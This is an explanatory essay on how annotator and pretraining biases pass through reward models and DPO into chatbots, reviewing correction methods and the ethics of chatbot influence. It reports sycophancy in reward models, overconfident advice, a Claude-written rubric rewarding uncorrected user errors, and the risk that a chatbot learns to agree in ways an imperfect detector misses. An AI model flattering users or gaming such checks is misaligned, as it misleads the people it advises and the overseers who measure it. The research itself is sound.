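Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which already has leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about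 relationships, such as "love" and "friends". An earlier comparison found the same contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same labels.

The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed this difference in the probabilities they gave these words. To see whether labels could remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one on each base, with identical labels and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma model's scores for achievement words and the Llama model's scores for relationship words rose. With about 77,000 labels, it stopped narrowing a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 labels or more to largely remove the gap. In a test with a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000 labels.

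One-word answers are a narrow test, and valuing freedom over love is not a social prejudice. There is some evidence that the influence extends to full answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reward models rank answers from their own family of base models slightly higher.

A bias from pretraining can affect a chatbot twice, through both the reference model and the reward model. Suppose the reference model produces "freedom" twice as often as "love", and a reward model built on the same base scores "freedom" 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal chatbot's odds of producing "freedom" rather than "love" are 2 × e, or about 5.4 to 1. Without the inherited difference in reward, they would have stayed at 2 to 1. Someone who saw the ratio grow during preference learning might blame the annotators, even if no label involved freedom or love.

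Comparing reward models with different bases but the same labels can help separate the influence of the labels from that of the base models. Any difference between the reward models must come from the base models or from chance in training. A bias they share may come from the labels or from the web text that all the base models learned from, which is mostly in standard English.

### How pooling favours the majority

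Even when labels are collected without bias, ordinary preference learning doesn't treat all groups alike, because it fits a single reward to everyone's choices. Suppose 70% of annotators belong to a group that chooses style A over style B 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose A only 20% of the time. Together they choose A in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of comparisons. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out using both styles equally often, the ideal chatbot after training uses A more than 99% of the time, so the minority almost never gets B, even though it prefers B 80% of the time.

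The Community Alignment dataset contains a real disagreement of this kind, over lists and paragraphs. In the pooled labels, answers in paragraphs win only about 26% of comparisons at equal length. At the same β, the formula would divide the odds of an answer in paragraphs by about 35,000, though real training would shift them far less. Since this preference varies between social groups, the resulting format would suit some better than others.

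In PRISM, answers that declined to give opinions on controversial topics won about 43% of comparisons. This split could mean that a steady minority wants chatbots not to give opinions, or that most participants wavered from one conversation to the next. The pooled figure is the same in both cases, but only a steady minority would consistently get answers it likes less. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated choices from the same people. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues used a few choices from each annotator to adjust the weights of some attributes. This improved their predictions of that person's other choices, so at least some of the disagreement in that dataset is stable.

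Pooling gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, unlike a simple majority vote. If four-fifths of annotators choose A 60% of the time and the remaining fifth choose it only 5% of the time, A wins 49% of comparisons, so a minority with a strong preference can outweigh a majority with a weak one. If the minority were only one-tenth of annotators, A would still win 54% of comparisons even if they chose B every time.

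A model can still learn to respond differently to minority users if their prompts reveal their group, for instance through dialect. But it would need enough labels from such conversations, and these are scarce for African American English.

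## Can the transmission be measured and reduced?

Developers can correct for a bias that annotators share by changing the preference labels, the reward model or the training objective. Experiments with each method have reduced the influence of attributes that researchers chose in advance, such as length or the names in a signature. The tendency to agree with the user has proved harder to correct, and reducing the influence of one attribute can increase that of another.

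### Auditing and relabelling the data

The method Movva and colleagues applied to seven datasets can also find individual labels worth checking. In the LMArena data, it found pairs in which the voter preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels, starting with the clearest cases, and trained a small reward model on the modified data. They tested the model on RewardBench 2, which requires picking the best of four answers, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

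With the original labels, the reward model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, so it had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, it was right on 46.2%, still less than half, and its results in other areas, such as mathematics, stayed about the same. The reported gain of "37%" is in percentage points. The researchers did not train a chatbot with this reward model, so the effect on a chatbot's refusals is unknown.

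Reversing a label replaces the voter's judgment with the researchers'. Few people would object when the voter had chosen a response with instructions for a crime. But reversing labels that favor informal language or jokes would just replace one group's taste with another's.

Labels can influence chatbots even if nobody trains on them, because developers also use Arena's votes to compare models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who released whichever version ranked highest could therefore pass on the voters' dislike of refusals to its chatbot.

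*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for biases that come from annotators' working conditions, such as long exposure to distressing material. Suppose annotators choose the more soothing of two replies 50% of the time when rested and 70% when under strain. If they give half their labels under strain, the soothing reply wins 60% of comparisons overall, and a reward model learns this as an ordinary preference. Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal the bias, because the preferences of people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

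The proposal contains five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Public datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify annotators, but they rarely record workload, breaks or what the annotator had read before. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate or label harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot replies.

The audit would also look for signs of strain in finished chatbots, such as very quick and intense emotional validation. This would be weak evidence on its own, since training for warmth could produce the same style. Giving the same annotators the same pairs at the start and end of a shift would be more informative, and companies that hire annotators could easily do it.

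### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the labels. Whenever a user states or implies something false, training would subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The aim is to stop training from making agreement more common than it was in the reference model. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

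$$\lambda(x)=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average weights of answers with and without the attribute, which here is agreement. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, $m_1$ was 57.7 times $m_0$. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 57.7, or 0.405, which equals the reward gap. Subtracting it gives the two groups equal average weight, so the rate of agreement stays where it was. If corrections already have the larger weight, the penalty is zero.

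The penalty does not change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the chatbots that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference model, the one trained with the penalty is closest to the chatbot that ordinary training would have produced. In that sense, the penalty preserves as much as possible of what the chatbot learned from the labels.

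The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. An AI judge, a small classifier, or a probe of a model's internal activations could do this. But agreement is often implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that support the user's view. A chatbot trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The system must also identify when the user's belief is false, or it will penalize agreement with users who are right.

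Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. They expect that calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty holds the average rate of agreement steady, but the rate could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

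### Editing the reward model

In March 2026, Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. All five showed biases related to length, expressions of doubt, the order of the options and agreement with the user.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two versions of a correct one, the original and a padded version nearly three times as long. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference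 for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

All five models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding this hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest an answer. The table shows how often the model favoured the user's suggestion.

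| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen base, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama base, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen base, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama base, 8 billion | 58% | 100% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa base (older) | 63% | 60% |

Even the best model sided with a mistaken user about a quarter of the time on questions it could otherwise answer. The Allen Institute's model ranked near the top overall but did little better than the oldest model on this test, so a high overall score is a poor indicator of this bias.

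The researchers then tried to remove the biases without retraining. For hedges, they gave a reward model pairs of texts that were identical except for the hedge, and averaged its internal activations for each kind of text. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of activations, and they removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its reward. This method reduced the length and hedging biases, and reduced the order bias in three of the five models. With the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

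The same edit failed for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The models seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether or not the user is right.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the reward model more selectively in *BIASREDUCER*. They first train a small network to recognise attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy in the model's activations. For each attribute, they find how far they can change the model's final layer without losing much accuracy. For each new set of answers, the system then chooses at most a few edits, favouring attributes that vary most with the reward and edits that change the scores most. This choice does not require labels showing which answers people preferred.

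The edit raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on one test of bias and 6.9 on another. On a third test, which consists of Arena comparisons where style conflicts with the voters' choice, average accuracy rose 18 points, from 33% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots with one of the reward models, before and after the edit. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the chatbots' answers for verbosity and sycophancy, where lower is better, and for quality, where higher is better.

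| Chatbot and reward | Average words | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

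This is better evidence than a score on a reward-model test because it shows a change in what chatbots wrote. The drop in sycophancy does not contradict the failed edit by Fein and colleagues, because sycophancy was already rare in these answers and the table does not show whether the chatbots also became less willing to agree with users who were right.

### Adjusting the objective

DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so Ferrara and colleagues changed its objective. Their bias-adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO, adds a term for the annotator's bias and minimises

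$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big]+\theta_k\,\big[g(x,y_c)-g(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the same as in ordinary DPO. In the second, $g$ again marks whether an answer has the attribute, and $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias. Setting every $\theta_k$ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

The new term changes how much the chatbot learns from each label. In ordinary DPO, every label has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. With the new term and an estimated bias of 1, the weight falls to 0.27 when only the chosen answer has the attribute, because bias already explains part of the choice. It rises to 0.73 when the annotator chose against the bias. When both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the weight is the same as in ordinary DPO.

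Training estimates the biases and adjusts the chatbot at the same time. The simplest version uses one bias for all annotators, and a fuller version adds each person's deviation from the average. The table gives results for the simplest version. The first four rows cover the planted names, and the last two cover MultiPref's real annotators.

| Attribute and model | Reference model | Ordinary DPO | BA-DPO |
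|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded name, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.549 |
| Black-coded name, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.608 |
| Woman-coded name, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 |
| Black-coded name, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 |
| Length in tokens, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Length in tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 |

Across both versions, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the planted bias in these two models and about half of the added length. After BA-DPO removed the signatures, an automatic judge rated the answers about as highly as those from ordinary DPO. No such comparison is possible for length because the judge's scores rose with length.

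Removing half of the added length may be about right, because some longer answers are better. After ordinary DPO, the smaller model predicted annotators' choices 12.6 percentage points more accurately when the answers differed clearly in length than when they did not. After BA-DPO, this accuracy gap was about 2 points or less, which suggests little of the bias remained in how the model ranked answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 9.5 points to between 3 and 5.

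The votes can't show how much of a shared preference is bias, and both the bias term and the chatbot could learn that preference, so the correction depends on how training proceeds. Ferrara and colleagues start the bias term at zero and let it change quickly, so it learns most of the preference before the chatbot can. In a test where the chatbot learned four times as fast as in their usual setup, BA-DPO removed only 72% of one planted bias and 55% of the other. When each annotator had a separate bias term with no shared average, the terms adjusted too slowly, and the method removed just 17% of the added length.

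BA-DPO also corrects only the attributes that developers declare. When the researchers declared gender but not race, the model still had a 0.986 probability of signing with a black-coded name. Even the gender bias fell by only 28%, because the model converged on the names of black women, which satisfied both preferences.

### How one correction strengthens another attribute

Attributes often occur together, so changing the reward for one can change how often the others appear. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.2 for a hedge, but hedged answers tend to be longer and gain 0.2 for their length. The two effects cancel, and training doesn't change the rate of hedging. If a developer then removes the reward for length to correct that bias, hedged answers score 0.2 less than the others. With β at 0.1, ideal training divides the odds of a hedge by about 7.4, so a hedging rate of 50% falls to 12%.

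Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar pattern in a real model. They trained a small Llama chatbot by reinforcement learning, reducing its reward for each token it wrote. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these problems.

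The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which shows that the penalty caused the shift, though how it did so is less clear. Training may have removed hedges because they add words, or shorter answers may have left less room for reasoning.

Ferrara and colleagues saw something similar in R-DPO, an existing version of DPO with a length penalty. In place of the bias term, R-DPO adds α times the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. The developer fixes α in advance, whereas BA-DPO estimates the bias from the votes. At the published value of 0.02, a chosen answer 100 tokens longer adds 2 to the log-odds, which assumes that length alone would make annotators choose it 88% of the time. MultiPref's annotators chose clearly longer answers only 73% of the time, and some of those answers were presumably better.

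In a single run with the small Qwen model, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length. The share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO, and the automatic judge rated the answers below those of the reference model. With α reduced to 0.005, the method removed 77 to 89% of the length that DPO had added. But the model then became worse at predicting annotators' choices when the answers differed in length, which suggests that it had come to favour the shorter one. Reaching a target average length therefore does not show that a bias has gone.

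Flattery may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length could favour endorsement. But sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

Standard tests can miss all of this because they score a fixed set of answers, while a chatbot trained on the corrected reward writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and correction can improve one chatbot and harm another if the two start from different reference models, even though the scores on every such test are identical.

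A correction can also appear to work across a whole test set but fail among answers to the same prompt, which are what training compares. The researchers re-tested a published method that reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a test set from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

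Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to show that the bias had been removed without shifting to other attributes. Twelve showed that a trained or selected model had improved, but did not report the effects on a stated set of other attributes. They recommend testing corrections on at least two reference models and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, although these tests would still not rule out changes in attributes that were not measured.

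### Rewards for groups and individuals

Pooling everyone's labels imposes the majority's taste on people who don't share it, so an obvious alternative is to fit separate rewards. This helps when annotators disagree, but not when they all share a bias. Ferrara and colleagues tried a method that sorts annotators into types and trains a chatbot for each. It failed to recover the three groups of 20 in the planted data and put at least 54 of the 60 annotators into one type. It also left the preference for woman-coded names almost as strong as ordinary DPO did. All three groups had that preference, so even a perfect sorting would have kept it.

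Rewards fitted to individuals could also create echo chambers. Someone who prefers answers that match their politics would get more of them, and a reward that captured all of a person's preferences would include how much they like being agreed with. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, even a short profile of the user made chatbots more sycophantic.

Movva and colleagues suggest personalising only attributes that carry little risk. For each annotator in Community Alignment, they used up to 16 conversations to estimate a single preference, for paragraphs or lists. This improved their predictions of that person's other choices by 1.1% on a standard measure of accuracy. The gain is small, but it comes from only one attribute. Personalising that attribute could give users the layout they prefer without changing the opinions they read.

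Any system that estimates each annotator's biases has to keep records of individual people. The fuller version of BA-DPO estimated the biases of 60 simulated annotators, and its estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the values planted in the simulation. A company could use such estimates to identify biased annotators during labelling. Ferrara and colleagues advise treating the estimates as personal data.

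### Written principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for using feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which could avoid annotators' biases. People can read, criticise and change a written principle. A preference for sympathy may go unnoticed in thousands of labels, whereas writing it into a rubric takes a deliberate decision.

But principles rarely settle every question of style. If a judge has to choose the more helpful of two equally accurate answers, the choice will depend on its own preferences. Automatic judges seem to share some human preferences. AlpacaEval, a widely used test with an AI judge, has a version that adjusts for the length of answers. The reward model that Ferrara and colleagues used as a judge gave its lowest average score to the 8-billion-parameter reference model, whose answers were the shortest, and its highest to the version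 with the longest answers. The scores alone cannot show whether the longer answers were better.

Automatic judges can also have stylistic biases of their own. Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 answers were of each of ten language models, and compared this with the answers' rewards. All five reward models they tested favoured or penalised some models' styles. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular styles. A chatbot trained on such rewards could sound more like a particular family of models, even if no annotator preferred that style.

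Most of this evidence concerns reward models, and an AI model that applies a written principle may behave differently. Written principles can still reward bad answers, though. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, Claude wrote a rubric for social harmony that explicitly rewarded leaving a user's factual error uncorrected. Researchers could test whether AI judges share people's tastes by giving both the same pairs of answers, identical in content but different in style, and comparing how often each chose the more confident or polished version.

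### Which rate is right?

All these corrections require someone to decide which attributes count as bias and how common they should be. BA-DPO normally leaves an attribute at about the rate it had in the reference model. Ferrara and colleagues call that rate an accident of pretraining, and nothing guarantees that it is fair. The agreement penalty has the same limitation, since it stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove any that the reference model already had.

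A developer can set a target instead. To move an attribute from a rate $p$ to a rate $t$, the reward for the attribute has to change by

$$c=\beta\left[\ln\frac{t}{1-t}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

After ordinary DPO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used a woman-coded name with a probability of 0.967. Lowering that to 0.5 with β at 0.1 takes a change of −0.34. Ferrara and colleagues tried this correction on the smaller Qwen model, using its own answers with the names swapped, without human labels. After they adjusted for training that stopped short of the target, the average probability was 0.50 for woman-coded names and 0.47 for black-coded ones. In one run, though, 69% of the signatures the model wrote still had a black woman's name, because the usual settings for generating text favour names with a common beginning. So a developer also has to decide whether the target applies to the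 model's probabilities or to the text users read.

Half is a reasonable target for a name, but most attributes have no fixed target. The right rate of agreement depends on how often users are right, and the right rate of hedging depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The right length depends on what the person needs, such as a quick answer or help learning a subject. Ferrara and colleagues recommend that the people affected help decide what to treat as bias. Impartial annotators might settle the right level for first names, but for sympathy or confidence, someone would first have to decide what an unbiased preference is.

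## When is this influence on users wrong?

A developer who decides how confident or sympathetic a chatbot should sound also decides how it will influence its readers. Much of that influence is harmless, like that of a doctor's good bedside manner. Lodoen and Orchard argue that chatbots also influence people at a deeper level than the wording of an answer, through the rules that govern how people and chatbots interact.

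They take this idea from Ian Bogost, a scholar of media and video games. Bogost's term procedural rhetoric means "the art of persuasion through rule-based representations and interactions", rather than through words or pictures. For example, a game about running a city might make shops close and residents leave whenever the player raises taxes, and make the city grow whenever the player lowers them. Players must keep taxes low to win, so they may come to believe that low taxes are good for cities, even though they never read that claim in the game. Another designer could have written rules under which taxes pay for schools that attract new residents, but the player sees only one set of rules and can't change it.

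### Language, information and relationships

Lodoen and Orchard apply the idea to three things people do with chatbots, starting with language. A chatbot that always answers in one kind of English implies that good answers sound like that. The annotators' choices helped set this standard, but users can't find out who the annotators were or which answers they rejected. Lodoen and Orchard therefore call the chatbot's text an "authorless" argument for correct forms of expression.

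Chatbots also change how people look for information. Someone who searches for "penguins" gets pages of sources and has to judge which ones to read, while someone who asks a chatbot about penguins gets one readable summary that sounds as if a knowledgeable person wrote it. The search engine also ranks its results, as Lodoen and Orchard acknowledge, but it leaves more of the comparing to the user. In their view, the chatbot promotes a particular way of learning, whatever its summary says about penguins.

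Lodoen and Orchard's last example is relationships. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI follow social scripts, such as cheering up a user who sounds sad or returning affection. People follow these scripts too, but they get tired, fall ill and have moods. Lodoen and Orchard worry that users of an always-available companion will come to expect too much of friends and partners. In 2023 Replika added a feature called Relationship Bond, which rewarded users for treating their companion well. Lodoen and Orchard point out that this resembles the training of a chatbot, except that the user is the one learning from rewards.

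### How much of this comes from feedback?

Lodoen and Orchard analyse procedures and don't measure what users believe or do, so their claims about effects are hypotheses. They also credit feedback training with changes that have other causes. Supervised fine-tuning already teaches a model to answer questions in conversational prose, so people would have moved from searching to asking even without preference labels. A smaller claim is that labels can make the penguin summary longer, warmer or more confident.

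Their claim that human feedback makes a chatbot's text more natural has a similar problem. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models wrote less like people than pretrained ones did. Chatbots may still set a standard that people copy, though it isn't simply natural English.

The evidence is weakest for companion apps. Replika said in 2023 that it intended to use RLHF, and Lodoen and Orchard could not confirm that any other companion app used it. Their worry doesn't depend on RLHF, though, because a developer can make a chatbot affectionate just by instructing it to be.

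Chatbots also differ from the city game in an ethically important way. The game's designer chose the tax rules and may have wanted players to learn a lesson from them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) uses a standard definition of persuasion as a deliberate effort to change someone's mind through communication, where that person has some freedom to resist. Under this definition, a speaker who changes your mind without meaning to has influenced you but hasn't persuaded you. A preference for firm answers that entered a chatbot unnoticed through its labels also influences readers without anyone intending it.

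Calling this influence "authorless" goes too far, however. Hinton (2025), in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, uses the term "zero persona" for the people who create and control a chatbot and whose choices shape its voice. Perhaps nobody decided that the chatbot should sound overconfident, but the company chose the annotators, wrote their instructions, set β and released the result. It can be held responsible for those decisions even if it didn't foresee their effect.

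### One answer, three accounts of manipulation

Suppose a user's eleven-year-old car needs a new $1,800 gearbox, and the user asks a chatbot whether to repair the car or replace it. A good mechanic would call it a close decision. The chatbot says it is very sorry the user has to deal with this, then tells them to definitely replace the car because a repair at that age won't pay for itself. The user sells the car. The chatbot learned both the sympathy and the certainty from annotators' choices, and nobody at the company meant to push people into selling their cars.

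On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, while rational persuasion offers reasons that the person recognises and acts on. The reply does offer a reason, which is the car's age. If the user weighed that against the price of another car, the reply engaged their reason. If they agreed because it sounded so sure, the case is less clear, since tone can be evidence. McKenna discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that employers who automatically enrol staff in a pension are implicitly recommending it, and that staff who trust their employer have some reason to follow the recommendation. Likewise, it makes sense to rely on a confident tone if confident answers are usually right.

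A chatbot's confident tone is only a partial guide to whether it is right. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, confident answers were right more often than hedged ones, but still wrong nearly half the time. Preference learning can make tone even less reliable, because reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, even when people rejected those answers. So the certainty in the car reply may have given the user bad evidence to reason from, rather than bypassing their reason.

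Another view is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main theories and cites a definition by Daniel Susser and colleagues, on which manipulators covertly target weaknesses in how people make decisions. The user can see the sympathy and certainty in the reply but not where they came from, and may not notice their effect. It is less clear that anyone targeted a weakness, since the training aimed only at approval. The same doubt arises for Robert Noggle's account, also in the review, which defines manipulation as trickery or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The reply applies no pressure, and it isn't obvious that it can count as trickery if nobody is trying to trick the user.

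Hidden influence is also common in ordinary kindness. Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as hand over money, and to rate 40 techniques from 1 to 7. On average, participants rated being friendly and helpful highest for hidden intentions (5.06) and lowest for harm (2.11). They also rated it the most effective (4.23), just ahead of giving logical reasons (4.17). They rated threats the most harmful and the most open. Participants evidently did not take hidden intentions as a sign of harm, although a friendly approach is hard to defend against when it works and nobody sees through it. The ratings describe an imagined human persuader with something to gain, so they are only loosely relevant to a chatbot.

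A more recent account, which the philosopher Michael Klenk has defended, defines manipulation by indifference. A manipulator picks a way of influencing people because it works and doesn't care whether it helps them see good reasons. This is close to Harry Frankfurt's description of bullshit as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The account fits the car reply well, since the chatbot says "definitely" because annotators preferred firm answers, however strong or weak the case for replacing the car is. But a language model may not be able to care about anything, in which case the indifference has to be the developer's. A company was indifferent in this sense if it trained on approval and never checked whether its chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy, but not if it measured the mismatch and tried to reduce it, even if it only partly succeeded.

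Small changes to the case make the accounts disagree.

| Version of the case | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confidence is justified, and the user doesn't notice its effect | Acceptable, since the tone is good evidence | Doubtful | Acceptable if the developer checked, doubtful if it was luck |
| The confidence is unjustified, and the user doesn't notice its effect | Wrong, or at least misleading | Wrong, if it exploits a weakness | Wrong if the developer didn't check |
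| The confidence is unjustified, and the user knows chatbots do this but is swayed anyway | Wrong | Acceptable, since nothing is hidden | Wrong if the developer didn't check |

The last row counts against the hidden-influence account, because someone who knows that chatbots exaggerate their certainty but can't fully discount it is no better off for knowing. It also makes no difference to the user whether anyone intended the effect, since either way they mistook a close decision for an easy one. Intention matters more for blame. A company could plead ignorance in 2022, but researchers have since published the evidence about reward models and confidence, so a developer who still doesn't check for this effect is at least careless.

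The sympathy is harder to fault because it contains no claim about the gearbox. It would be a problem if it made the user less likely to question the verdict, or if training for warmth had made the chatbot less accurate, as Ibrahim and colleagues found it can. But warmth can also help people think. McKenna describes a proposal by Dan Kahan, who studies science communication, to present climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation. McKenna argues that people persuaded this way are still responding rationally to the evidence, because the framing only removed an obstacle to considering it. Sympathy might similarly help a worried user consider a correction.

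### When does an annotator's taste count?

The car owner could also ask why a stranger's preference for firm verdicts should affect the advice they get. Coyne distinguishes between the roles an annotator can play, and the answer depends on which one the stranger was playing.

If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgment, their tastes should shape the chatbot only as far as the designers would endorse them, and the designers can overrule them at will. Coyne puts InstructGPT's annotators in this role, partly because OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Annotators in this role have no authority to pass on a taste that the designers never noticed and would have rejected.

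If annotators prefer firm verdicts, that may be evidence that users will too, but only if the annotators resemble the users or understand them well. The few dozen people who produced most of the early labels are a poor sample of the people who now use chatbots. The preference is also not evidence that a particular verdict is right, such as that a user should get rid of their car.

Authority is different, because it makes a person's choice count because of who they are, even if the designers think the choice is mistaken. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has this authority. A representative group might have it if the company had also agreed to accept its decisions, making the group a kind of "mini-legislature". Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Anthropic's method, comes close, since an outside group chosen to be representative decides on the principles and an AI model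 applies them.

None of these roles therefore justifies passing on an annotator's accidental taste. That alone doesn't make it wrong for a chatbot to have that taste, since it has to write in some style. Coyne would mostly leave style to the designers, because there is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and a company has property rights in its product and a reputation that depends on how the chatbot talks. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election, Coyne prefers annotators with authority, and for medication doses, annotators who can provide evidence about the facts.

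Confidence doesn't fit neatly into this division. The word "definitely" is part of the reply's style, but it also overstates the strength of the evidence. By Coyne's reasoning, it should then fall under factual accuracy, where a company's property rights don't justify the influence. Coyne recommends labeling each quality separately, which would let a company have experts judge confidence and its designers decide about bullet points. The experiments on warmth suggest a limit to this approach, since training that targeted only tone also changed how often the models were right.

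Coyne also warns against companies presenting their annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the results. Responsibility for harmful answers would then appear to shift to the annotators, which would be especially unfair to those who had little time to check the facts.

### Every style persuades

A developer could defend the car reply by pointing out that every answer has a style. Even the plainest prose has what the philosopher Vid Simoniti calls the "objective style", which presents evidence and arguments without the speaker's personality. McKenna shows that this style can also mislead. A historian who reports only true facts can still deceive readers by choosing only those that flatter a favourite figure.

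This influence can also put pressure on people. McKenna borrows George Tsai's example of a father who bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, and she may be rational to accept them, but hearing them from her father at the wrong moment makes it harder for her to think the choice through for herself. McKenna adds the case of a doctor who argues at length for a medical device and also controls which treatments the patient can get. So even advice that leads someone to a rational conclusion can fail to respect their right to decide.

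A chatbot that calmly listed eight reasons to replace the car and none to keep it would therefore be no better, and the user might trust it more because it sounded neutral. The experiments on political persuasion support this, since chatbots told to rely on facts and evidence changed opinions more than those told to use psychological techniques.

But some styles are better than others. A chatbot that says "probably" when it is probably right also has a style, and fewer of its users will be mistaken about the odds. This matters most when people aren't reading closely. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory McKenna draws on, people weigh arguments when an issue matters to them and they have time, and otherwise rely on quick cues. Many people use chatbots to save time, so they may often rely on tone as one of those cues.

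The other defence is that users like this style. That is a good reason for headings, length and sympathy, since it would be paternalistic to insist on cold replies for someone who wants kind ones. It is a weaker reason for certainty and agreement, because users can't see from the reply what they lose by them. The car owner would probably give the reply a thumbs-up, but might not have done so after learning that the decision was close. Liking an answer doesn't mean agreeing to the false impression it leaves. The defence also fails for the minority who dislike the prevailing style. A setting for format or warmth would serve them better.

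### Companionship and trust

Warmth matters differently when a user comes back to it every evening. A friend's sympathy is a sign of goodwill, partly because friends have limited time and could spend it on someone else. A chatbot's sympathy is available to every user at any hour, so it is little evidence that anyone cares about this user. Hinton's zero persona is useful here because users judge the character of the voice they are talking to, while the intentions that affect them are the company's. The company may well want its users to flourish, but if it sells subscriptions, it also has a reason to want them to keep coming back.

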